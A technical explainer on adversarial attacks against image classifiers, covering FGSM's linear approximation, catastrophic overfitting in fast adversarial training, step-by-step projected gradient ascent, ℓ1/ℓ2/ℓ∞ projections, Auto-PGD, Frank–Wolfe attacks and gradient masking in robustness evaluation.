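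The close fit was found with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 brightness levels. For a smooth loss, the first-order gain grows in proportion to ε and the second-order term in proportion to ε². At the usual budget of 8/255, the second-order term would be about six times as large relative to the first-order gain, so the fit at 0.5% doesn't guarantee a close fit there.

### Linear pieces along the attack

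Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point on a line where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. Applying it to lines from test images to FGSM versions with a different label, they found that the lines crossed many pieces. For ordinarily trained networks, they report that the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction, though the ratio was 1 or less for about a quarter of the lines. They concluded that the linear explanation rests on the false assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece.

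Goodfellow and colleagues' argument only requires the model to be nearly linear along the path from the original image to the perturbed one. That path can cross many linear pieces and still meet this requirement if the gradient changes little between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each later piece, weighting the pieces by length, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

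A difference that large shows that the gradient isn't nearly constant, but the linear estimate of FGSM's effect need not be wrong by 250%, because its error depends only on the part of the change that lies along δ. Suppose the gradient g of a CIFAR-10 network has Gaussian entries and, as the input moves along δ, gains an extra component 2.5 times as long as g in a random direction. The FGSM perturbation matches the signs of g, so g contributes about 44ε‖g‖₂ to the slope along δ. The extra component typically contributes only 2.5ε‖g‖₂, or 6% as much, so the linear estimate would still be good.

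FGSM would still be a poor attack in this example. The new gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 2.7 times the old one's, so an attacker who recomputed the gradient could raise the loss much faster. So a network can be linear enough for FGSM to work as predicted and still be far from linear over the whole cube. Sotoudeh and Thakur's average doesn't show how closely real networks resemble this example, because it doesn't separate random changes in the gradient from changes along δ.

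Mądry and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the loss is not linear over the whole cube. Running PGD from many random starting points, they found adversarial perturbations with g·δ < 0, which would lower the loss if it were linear. As the budget grew, the perturbations that PGD found also became less correlated with the initial gradient, as one would expect if the linearisation error grows faster than the first-order gain. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find perturbations close to those from PGD.

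The evidence supports the linear approximation for perturbation budgets of about one brightness level. At 8/255, the initial gradient still gives a harmful direction for most networks, but often not the most harmful one.

### When training bends the loss

How linear the loss is also depends on training. Qin and colleagues measured the largest linearisation error anywhere in the cube,

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|.

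Qin and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD at ε = 8/255. γ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation in the cube can change the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so a network with a small gradient and a small γ is hard to attack. This isn't a guarantee in practice, because they estimated γ with a gradient search, which can miss the true maximum.

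Training on single steps can produce such a curved loss because, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes, a network can perform well against FGSM in two ways. It can have no harmful perturbations near its training images, which is the intended result, or linearisation can approximate its loss so badly that FGSM produces harmless images even though harmful ones exist nearby. Training may start towards the first solution and then switch abruptly to the second. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this switch *catastrophic overfitting*.

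Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw such a switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They also measured *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the cube around it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
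| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the switch, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step reached almost as high a loss as many. Afterwards, gradients at different points within the cube were nearly perpendicular. Anyone who tested the network only with FGSM would have concluded that its robustness had doubled.

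*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested FGSM steps of different sizes on a network that had overfitted in this way at a training budget of 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. If the loss were linear, a longer step in the same direction would always raise it further. The pattern resembles the example with one kink, in which half a step succeeds and the full step fails.

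How far the gradient turns also depends on curvature. A short step of size α in a direction v changes the gradient by about αHv. The part of this change perpendicular to g turns the gradient by an angle θ of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖₂/‖g‖₂, so for small θ the cosine between the old and new gradients is about 1 − θ²/2. FGSM training already computes both gradients, so monitoring this cosine takes almost no extra computation. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

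Even a tiny network's loss can be nonlinear enough to cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off. Small random noise turned nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

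The error depends on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which helps explain why shorter steps can delay the collapse. A common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the cube, take a step of 1.25ε and project back into the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated that the resulting perturbation is typically about as long in ℓ2 as an ordinary FGSM step of 7/255, which lowers ‖δ‖₂² by about a fifth compared with 8/255. Ordinary FGSM training with steps of 7/255 worked about as well as random starts, with a robust accuracy of 45.35% against 45.60%, while steps of 8/255 gave 36.35%. They stopped training before any collapse in all three cases.

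Training on long perturbations doesn't in itself reduce robust accuracy. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD perturbation to a corner of the cube during training, robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They chose each corner using several gradient steps, so the choice didn't depend on a single linear approximation.

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of FGSM-trained networks every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss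 varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, so minimizing the training loss does little to move the weights back.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a learned response. On this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation, which acts as the trigger. This may be compatible with Pan's explanation of why training doesn't undo the change, since it concerns what the network has learned.

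### A quadratic bound in the logits

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* limits the loss without assuming that the network is smooth. It treats the loss as a function of the logits. Let z be the logits at x, and let Δ be the change in them that a perturbation causes. Then

L(z + Δ) ≤ L(z) + Δ·∇L(z) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²,

where ∇L(z) is the gradient with respect to the logits. It equals the model's class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so it needs no backpropagation.

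The factor ¼ is half of ½, the largest possible curvature of cross-entropy. The curvature along a unit vector v with one entry per class is the variance of v's entries, weighted by the model's class probabilities. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range of a unit vector's entries is at most 2, so the curvature is at most ½.

This bound is quadratic in Δ, the change in the logits, whereas the earlier one is quadratic in the change in the input. It holds for any network, including one with many kinks, because it takes Δ as given. For the same reason, it doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the logits. If FGSM finds a harmless perturbation, Δ and the bound are both small, even when a much worse perturbation exists nearby.

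The paper uses the right-hand side as a training loss, with Δ computed from whatever attack the training method already uses. It tests nine training methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at ε = 8/255. Using the bound throughout training raised robust accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points for six methods and made almost no difference for two. Robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% for FGSM with random starts, which the paper attributes to the poor perturbations this method often generates. Accuracy on clean images fell for all nine methods.

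The curvature of the loss with respect to the input also generally decreased, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on 1,000 test images. Penalising large changes in the logits therefore seems to make the loss flatter around an image, although the bound doesn't require this.

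## Projected gradient ascent, step by step

The gradient can change as the input moves within the budget, so PGD recomputes it before each of many short steps. The name "projected gradient descent" is misleading because the attacker increases the loss. Cevher (2023) calls the name incorrect in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* and uses "ascent" instead. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent.

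### The algorithm

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a step size of α and T steps, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at δ = 0, or draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε and clip the image to the pixel range.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ, by backpropagation.
3. Take a step, u = δ + α·sign(g).
4. Project u onto the ε-ball. Under ℓ∞, this means replacing any coordinate above ε with ε and any below −ε with −ε.
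5. Clip x + u to the range from 0 to 1. The change that remains is the new δ.
6. If the loss at x + δ is the highest so far, save δ.
7. Return to line 2 until T steps are complete, then output the saved δ.

Line 6 matters because a step can lower the loss. It adds almost no computation, since computing the next gradient already involves computing the loss at the new point. With more than two classes, the point with the highest loss isn't always mislabelled, so the attacker should also save any point that the model mislabels.

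The attack takes T gradient computations, and FGSM is the case where δ starts at 0, α = ε and T = 1. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used typical settings, with 20 steps of ε/4 at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The loss levelled off before the last step.

### Direction and projection

The step direction in line 3 is easy to confuse with the projection in line 4. The step direction comes from the dual norm, so it depends on the norm of the budget: the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞, the gradient itself for ℓ2, and the coordinate with the largest derivative for ℓ1. The projection doesn't use the gradient. It moves a point that has left the permitted set to the nearest point inside it, measured by Euclidean distance whatever the norm of the budget.

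Textbook projected gradient ascent adds αg to δ and projects the result, without using the dual norm. A coordinate with a small derivative therefore moves only a little, whereas a sign step moves every coordinate by α unless its derivative is exactly zero. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that sign steps are equivalent to the textbook method with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each coordinate. That step size grows without limit as the derivative approaches zero, where an optimiser would normally take smaller steps.

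The size of a sign step doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is the length of the score gradient divided by 1 + e^margin. This divisor is about 21 at a margin of 3 and about 22,000 at a margin of 10. A textbook gradient step sized for an image with a margin of 3 would barely move one with a margin of 10, whereas a sign step moves both equally far. But the sign discards the relative sizes of the derivatives. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several attacks that use the raw or rescaled gradient for this reason, some of which produce images that fool other networks more often.

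The two methods agree when the step is very long. The projection of tg onto a ball is the point z that minimises

‖z − tg‖₂² = t²‖g‖₂² − 2t g·z + ‖z‖₂².

The first term doesn't depend on z, and for large t the second outweighs the third, so the nearest point is the one with the largest g·z. Under any norm, this point is the best perturbation from the dual-norm argument. For the ℓ∞ norm, Cevher shows that if α|gᵢ| exceeds ε in every coordinate, one textbook step from δ = 0 followed by clipping gives exactly the FGSM perturbation.

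### A worked example

Suppose that a perturbation of two coordinates changes the loss by

f(δ) = δ₁ + δ₂ − 10δ₂²,

and that ε = 0.2 under ℓ∞. The gradient is (1, 1 − 20δ₂), which equals (1, 1) at the start. Linearisation predicts a gain of 0.40 at the corner (0.2, 0.2). FGSM moves there and gains nothing, because the squared term cancels the whole 0.40.

The true maximum is at (0.2, 0.05), where the gain is 0.225. The table shows how sign steps of two sizes approach it.

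| Step | δ with α = 0.05 | Gain | δ with α = 0.04 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.075 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.064 |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.125 | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.096 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.175 | (0.12, 0.04) | 0.144 |
| 4 | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.225 | (0.16, 0.08) | 0.176 |
| 5 | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.225 | (0.20, 0.04) | 0.224 |
| 6 | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.225 | (0.20, 0.08) | 0.216 |

With steps of 0.05, δ₂ happens to reach its best value after one step. The derivative with respect to δ₂ is then zero, so δ₂ stays there while δ₁ keeps rising. The fifth step would take δ₁ to 0.25, and projection returns it to 0.20.

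With steps of 0.04, δ₂ never settles. The derivative with respect to δ₂ is positive at δ₂ = 0.04 and negative at δ₂ = 0.08, so δ₂ keeps jumping between the two. An attacker who saves the best point still ends up with 0.224, but has to shorten the steps to do better. From (0.20, 0.04), steps of 0.02 make δ₂ alternate between 0.06 and 0.04, which are equally good, and a step of 0.01 reaches the maximum.

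Textbook steps with α = 0.04 avoid this problem because the derivative shrinks as δ₂ approaches 0.05, so δ₂ moves to 0.04, 0.048, 0.0496 and so on.

### Three projections

To project a point u onto the ε-ball, we find the z in the ball that minimises ½‖z − u‖₂². If u is already in the ball, the projection is u itself. Otherwise, the projection depends on which norm defines the ball.

Under ℓ∞, the squared distance has one term for each coordinate, and the budget limits each coordinate separately. We can therefore minimise each term by itself by moving uᵢ to the nearest value in [−ε, ε].

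Under ℓ2, the triangle inequality gives ‖u − z‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ‖z‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ε for any z in the ball. The point εu/‖u‖₂ is at distance ‖u‖₂ − ε from u, so no point in the ball is closer. Projection therefore shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

Under ℓ1, the coordinates share the budget. Each zᵢ should have the same sign as uᵢ or be zero, so only the magnitudes aᵢ = |zᵢ| remain to be found. We add a price λ for each unit of budget and minimise

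½(aᵢ − |uᵢ|)² + λaᵢ

for each coordinate, with aᵢ ≥ 0. The derivative is zero at aᵢ = |uᵢ| − λ, and if that is negative the best choice is zero. So aᵢ is the larger of |uᵢ| − λ and 0, a rule known as *soft thresholding*. The price λ has to make the magnitudes add up to ε. To find it, we sort the |uᵢ| from largest to smallest. If k coordinates stay nonzero, λ is the sum of the k largest magnitudes minus ε, divided by k. The right k is the largest for which the kth magnitude still exceeds λ.

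Here are the three projections of u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) with ε = 0.4:

| Norm | Rule | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | clip each coordinate to [−ε, ε] | (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) |
| ℓ2 | multiply by ε/‖u‖₂ | (0.34, −0.20, 0.07) |
| ℓ1 | subtract λ = 0.2 from each magnitude, stopping at zero | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |

Clipping and rescaling take time proportional to d, the number of coordinates. The ℓ1 projection takes time proportional to d log d because it requires sorting.

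### Adding the pixel range

Under ℓ∞, the set of points that satisfy both the perturbation limit and the pixel range is still a box. Clipping each coordinate to its interval in that box projects exactly onto the set, so one clip can replace lines 4 and 5 of the algorithm.

Under ℓ2, rescaling and then clipping to the pixel range gives a permitted perturbation, but not always the nearest one. Projecting and then clipping does more harm under ℓ1, where budgets are larger. Suppose the first coordinate in the example can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches white, and the others are far from the limits of the pixel range. The ℓ1 projection is (0.3, −0.1, 0), and clipping turns it into (0.1, −0.1, 0), which uses only 0.2 of the 0.4 budget.

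The exact projection gives the unused budget to the other coordinates. Croce and Hein derived it in *Mind the Box*. The magnitudes still follow the soft-thresholding rule, but each one stops at γᵢ, the room that coordinate i has before it reaches the end of the pixel range:

|zᵢ| = min( max(|uᵢ| − λ, 0), γᵢ ).

If the magnitudes fit within the budget at λ = 0, λ stays at 0. In the example they add up to 0.5, which exceeds the budget of 0.4, and λ = 0.05 brings the sum down to 0.4. The projection is (0.1, −0.25, 0.05), which is closer to u than the shortcut's result.

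Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection never has a smaller ℓ1 norm than the shortcut's result, and has a larger one under mild conditions. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore can't reach some of the perturbations it is allowed to use. Both methods take time proportional to d log d, so the exact projection is essentially no slower. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it made existing ℓ1 attacks stronger in almost every comparison.

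### A cap on each coordinate

An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can concentrate it in a few large, visible changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much less effective such attacks are when no coordinate may change by more than a cap c. The projection uses the same formula, with γᵢ replaced by c wherever c is smaller, and the researchers found λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

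They ran three ℓ1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The selected caps were between 2/255 and 32/255, and the median share of the success rate kept was 97%.

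That median partly reflects the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%. The small size of the caps is more informative. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, succeeded on 89.0% of the images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Across the 18 combinations, the caps typically reduced the largest change to any coordinate by 80% and spread the perturbations over nearly three times as many coordinates.

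The attacker has to apply the cap at every step, as the table shows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255. The FMN attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

| Attack | Cap applied at every step | Cap applied only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 92.2% | 46.7% |
| FMN | 91.9% | 3.8% |

Clipping a finished perturbation removes its largest changes without reallocating that budget elsewhere. FMN lost 88 percentage points, probably because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of them restores the correct label.

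Against networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, however, every cap the researchers tried reduced APGD's success by more than 5% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These networks already resist small changes to many coordinates, so an ℓ1 attacker may need large changes.

Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked.

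### Starting points and step sizes

Starting at δ = 0 can fail when the gradient there is uninformative. For example, if the loss rises as δ² in one coordinate, its derivative at the original image is zero, and sign steps never move that coordinate. The derivative is nonzero at almost any random starting point, so sign steps move the coordinate to one end of its range or the other. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many points drawn uniformly from the cube to explore more of the loss surface inside it.

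A random start can also lead to a poor local maximum, so attackers often run the attack several times and keep the best result. If one run finds a harmful perturbation with probability 0.3, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The gain is smaller when most runs already succeed. On 700 ImageNet photographs, Shirian and colleagues raised the success rate of uncapped APGD from 88.7% with one run to 92.4% with five.

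The step size has to suit both the budget and the number of steps. A sign step moves each coordinate by at most α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. If Tα is less than ε, an attack that starts at δ = 0 can't use its full budget. This probably mattered in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), where PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets and overtook it only when the steps were at least 0.05. The paper attributes this to feature scaling, but the limit on total movement explains much of it, since ten steps of 0.01 can cover only a third of a budget of 0.3, which FGSM uses in full.

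The paper recommends α = ε/T, which is also a common choice for images. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255. An attack with this step size that starts from δ = 0 can't leave the cube, so projecting onto it never changes δ. But a coordinate reaches the edge of the cube only if all ten steps go the same way, and a single step in the opposite direction leaves it 3.2/255 short.

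Longer steps allow such corrections. Twenty steps of ε/4 can cover a distance of 5ε, enough to cross the cube and return. But longer steps also make the final oscillation larger, as in the worked example. With a fixed step size, an attack can't both cross the cube quickly and settle precisely, so attackers reduce the step size as the attack proceeds.

### Choosing the step size automatically

Auto-PGD (APGD) makes these choices without the user's help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that the user sets only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the cube at once, and at certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve them. It does so in either of two cases:

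- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. It explores the cube with long steps at first, then searches around the best point with shorter ones. In the worked example with α = 0.04, only about half of the steps raise the loss once δ₁ reaches 0.2, so the first rule would soon halve the step size.

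The checkpoints become more frequent over time. In a 100-step attack, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step size at all eight, the final step size is ε/128. APGD also adds momentum to each update by taking 75% of the newly projected step, adding 25% of the previous move, and projecting again. This reduces sudden reversals while the steps are long.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They tested 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness and gave every attack the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six versions on 32 networks. The average improvement was modest, with robust accuracy of 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the version that was most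 often the best of the six. A well-chosen fixed step size therefore does nearly as well on average, and the main benefit of APGD is that it removes the need to tune the step size for each network.

The ℓ1 version in *Mind the Box* also has to choose how many coordinates to move at each step. It starts with a fifth of them. At regular intervals, it counts the coordinates that the best perturbation changes and resets the number to two thirds of that count. The step size starts at ε and falls by a third at a time, to a minimum of ε/10, while the number of coordinates is stable. If that number drops noticeably, the step size returns to ε.

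A refinement runs the first 60% of the steps in larger balls, of radius 3ε and then 2ε, before projecting onto the ball of radius ε. The best perturbations tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the ℓ1 ball, which are hard to find from inside it, but they lie in the interior of a larger ball. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD, always moves the same share of coordinates. With 100 steps and ε = 12, the refined attack left a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points.

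### What convergence theory guarantees

For a *concave* function, one that never curves upwards, any local maximum over the ball is also the global one. If the curvature is at most K in magnitude, textbook steps with α = 1/K are certain to approach it. After T steps, f falls short of its maximum by at most

K‖δ* − δ⁰‖₂² / (2T),

where δ⁰ is the starting point and δ* is the maximum. The function in the worked example is concave with K = 20, so the right step size is 0.05 and the shortfall is at most 0.425/T. Longer steps can lose the guarantee. In that example, δ₂ fails to converge if α is more than 0.1.

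Sign steps of a fixed size have no such guarantee, even for concave functions, as the oscillation between 0.04 and 0.08 shows. Tao and colleagues restore convergence for concave problems by replacing the sign with a scaling based on all the gradients so far and shrinking the steps over time. Cevher justifies sign steps of varying length. Suppose f is concave and, for some constant M, a move of ℓ∞ size t in the best direction gains at least t‖g‖₁ − ½Mt². This lower bound is largest at t = ‖g‖₁/M, so away from the edges of the cube the steps should shrink in proportion to ‖g‖₁.

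These guarantees don't carry over to neural networks, whose loss isn't a concave function of the input. Logistic regression's loss is convex in the input, but PGD still maximizes it because the loss rises whenever the margin falls, and the margin is linear. Deep networks lack this structure. If a deep network's loss is smooth, theory guarantees only that PGD with suitable step sizes approaches a point where no permitted direction raises the loss to first order. Such a point can be a poor local maximum or not a maximum at all, and the kinks in ReLU networks break even the smoothness assumption. A loss that has levelled off therefore doesn't show that PGD has found the worst perturbation. The evidence that PGD usually does well on networks comes from experiments with many restarts.

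### Whether projection undoes progress

A projection could in principle cancel the gain from a step. To first order, this can't happen with textbook steps. Let δ⁺ be the point that results from adding αg to δ and projecting. Because δ is itself in the ball and δ⁺ is the nearest permitted point to δ + αg, the angle at δ⁺ between the directions to δ and to δ + αg is at least 90°. Written as a dot product, this condition becomes

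g·(δ⁺ − δ) ≥ ‖δ⁺ − δ‖₂² / α,

so the projected step still points uphill unless it has zero length. Sign steps under ℓ∞ have the same property for a simpler reason. Clipping can shorten the move of a coordinate or stop it, but can't reverse it. If the loss falls after a projected step of either kind, the cause is that the gradient changed along the way.

The argument doesn't cover attacks that follow a direction other than the gradient. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked networks that keep adjusting themselves to the images they receive. Each step of their attack combines the gradient of its main objective with a second gradient that keeps the attack hard to notice, then clips the result to an ℓ∞ ball. To test whether clipping did any harm, they reran the attack and discarded every update that failed to improve the main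 objective. This removed 3.2% to 3.4% of the updates and lowered the success rate by at most 0.38 percentage points. Even these failures weren't necessarily caused by clipping, since some of the updates may have been too long.

### Frank–Wolfe, which needs no projection

The Frank–Wolfe method uses the dual norm to choose a destination instead of a direction. At each step, the attacker finds v, the point of the ball with the largest g·v, and moves part of the way towards it:

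δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

The ball is convex and contains both δ and v, so it also contains every point between them, and the attacker never has to project. The usual share is γ = 2/(k + 2), where k is the number of completed steps. The first step has γ = 1 and goes all the way to v, so under ℓ∞ it is the same as FGSM.

In the worked example, δ₁ reaches 0.2 on the first step and stays there. δ₂ moves to 0.2, −0.067, 0.067, −0.04 and 0.04, and the total gains after each step are 0, 0.089, 0.222, 0.144 and 0.224. The method keeps overshooting, but by less as γ shrinks, and it needs no separate rule to reduce the steps.

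Frank–Wolfe also gives the attacker the *duality gap*, g·(v − δ), which equals ε‖g‖_q − g·δ, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm. For a concave function, the maximum exceeds the current value by at most this gap. At (0.20, 0.04) in the example, the gap is 0.24 − 0.208 = 0.032, although the value there is only 0.001 below the maximum. At (0.20, 0.05) the gap is zero, which proves that the point is the maximum. *SAIF* (2022), an attack built on Frank–Wolfe, cites a 1/T convergence rate for this gap in the concave case. For a smooth function that isn't concave, the known rate is 1/√T, and a small gap shows only that little first-order gain remains.

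It is unclear whether Frank–Wolfe makes a better attack than PGD. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, compared the two under ℓ1. On a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 64/255, ten steps of Frank–Wolfe lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1%, while ten of PGD lowered it to 94.2%. Frank–Wolfe was also about 100 times as fast.

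Neither difference seems to come from avoiding projection. Their PGD changed an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 values in each image, while Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three. With such a small ℓ1 budget, the best perturbation to first order changes a single value, so their PGD spread its budget over far too many values. The cause may be its direction or its implementation of the projection. The timings are also suspect, because FGSM, which needs no projection onto the ball, took about 120 times as long as one Frank–Wolfe step, though both compute one gradient. The budget was also about a fiftieth of the 12 that Croce and Hein use, so the results are weak evidence about attacks of normal strength.

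*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives a different reason to prefer the method. Frank–Wolfe can produce smaller perturbations because it moves through the interior of the ball by averaging, while PGD tends to end on or near the boundary. But if the loss is highest on the boundary, as in the worked example, any method that maximises it well also ends there. An attacker who wants a less visible perturbation has to change the objective.

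Dai and colleagues penalize large perturbations by subtracting λ‖δ‖∞ from the loss. They observe that ordinary attacks push a large share of coordinates to exactly ε or −ε, which produces visible speckle. They use the dual norm to rewrite the penalty as the largest value of z·δ over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ. Each step then needs two projections, a clip for δ and soft thresholding for z. They tested this on attacks that build the perturbation on one network and then use it against others. At a budget of 16/255, the visual difference measured by LPIPS fell by 17% on average, and the attacks succeeded at least as often.

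## What a projected gradient attack shows about robustness

If PGD changes the network's label for an image within the budget, the network is vulnerable at that image and budget, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image. If PGD fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

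Several attacks together give a tighter bound if an image counts as robust only when it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools the model on 60 of 100 images, another on 55, and both on 45. Together they fool it on 70, so the upper bound on robust accuracy drops from 40% with the first attack alone to 30%.

*Certified* methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation in the ball can change an image's label. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with such a proof for 93.32% of the test images at ε = 0.3. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, and a stronger set of attacks lowered this to 93.96%. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. Bounds this close are unusual. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training for large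 perturbations on CIFAR-10.

### The claim that PGD is universal

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack, which is why they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, Madry et al. started PGD at 100,000 random points in the cube and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, whether or not the network had adversarial training. Yet the runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the cube (an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255). On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.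 Many different perturbations are therefore about equally harmful, and a single run of PGD usually finds one of them.

This evidence doesn't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Random starting points cover very little of a high-dimensional cube. When d = 3,072, a region that spans 99% of the cube's width in every coordinate fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so 100,000 random points would almost certainly all miss it, though PGD can still climb into it from outside. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the maxima that gradients lead to from random points, but weak evidence about any others.

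Attack runs that end at similar losses can also end on different sides of a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% against one 40-step run per image and 90.4% against 20 such runs per image.

Madry and colleagues limit the attacker to using the loss gradient. They compare this limit to the one in cryptography, which assumes that attackers can do only a feasible amount of computation. The comparison is loose, because a real attacker can use methods that don't rely on the gradient. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation, arguing that a network is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

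### Gradient masking

A defence can stop PGD by making the gradient useless to the attacker, without removing any harmful perturbations. This is called *gradient masking*. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But if pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can push about 44% of them across a rounding threshold. Each of those values then jumps by a whole level, about 36/255, more than four times the budget.

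Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that results from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way around each.

| Kind | Cause | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation such as rounding has no useful derivative | Use the derivative of a smooth approximation |
| Stochastic gradients | The network or its preprocessing is random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
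| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The input passes through a very long chain of computation | Change variables or approximate, so that the gradient can bypass the chain |

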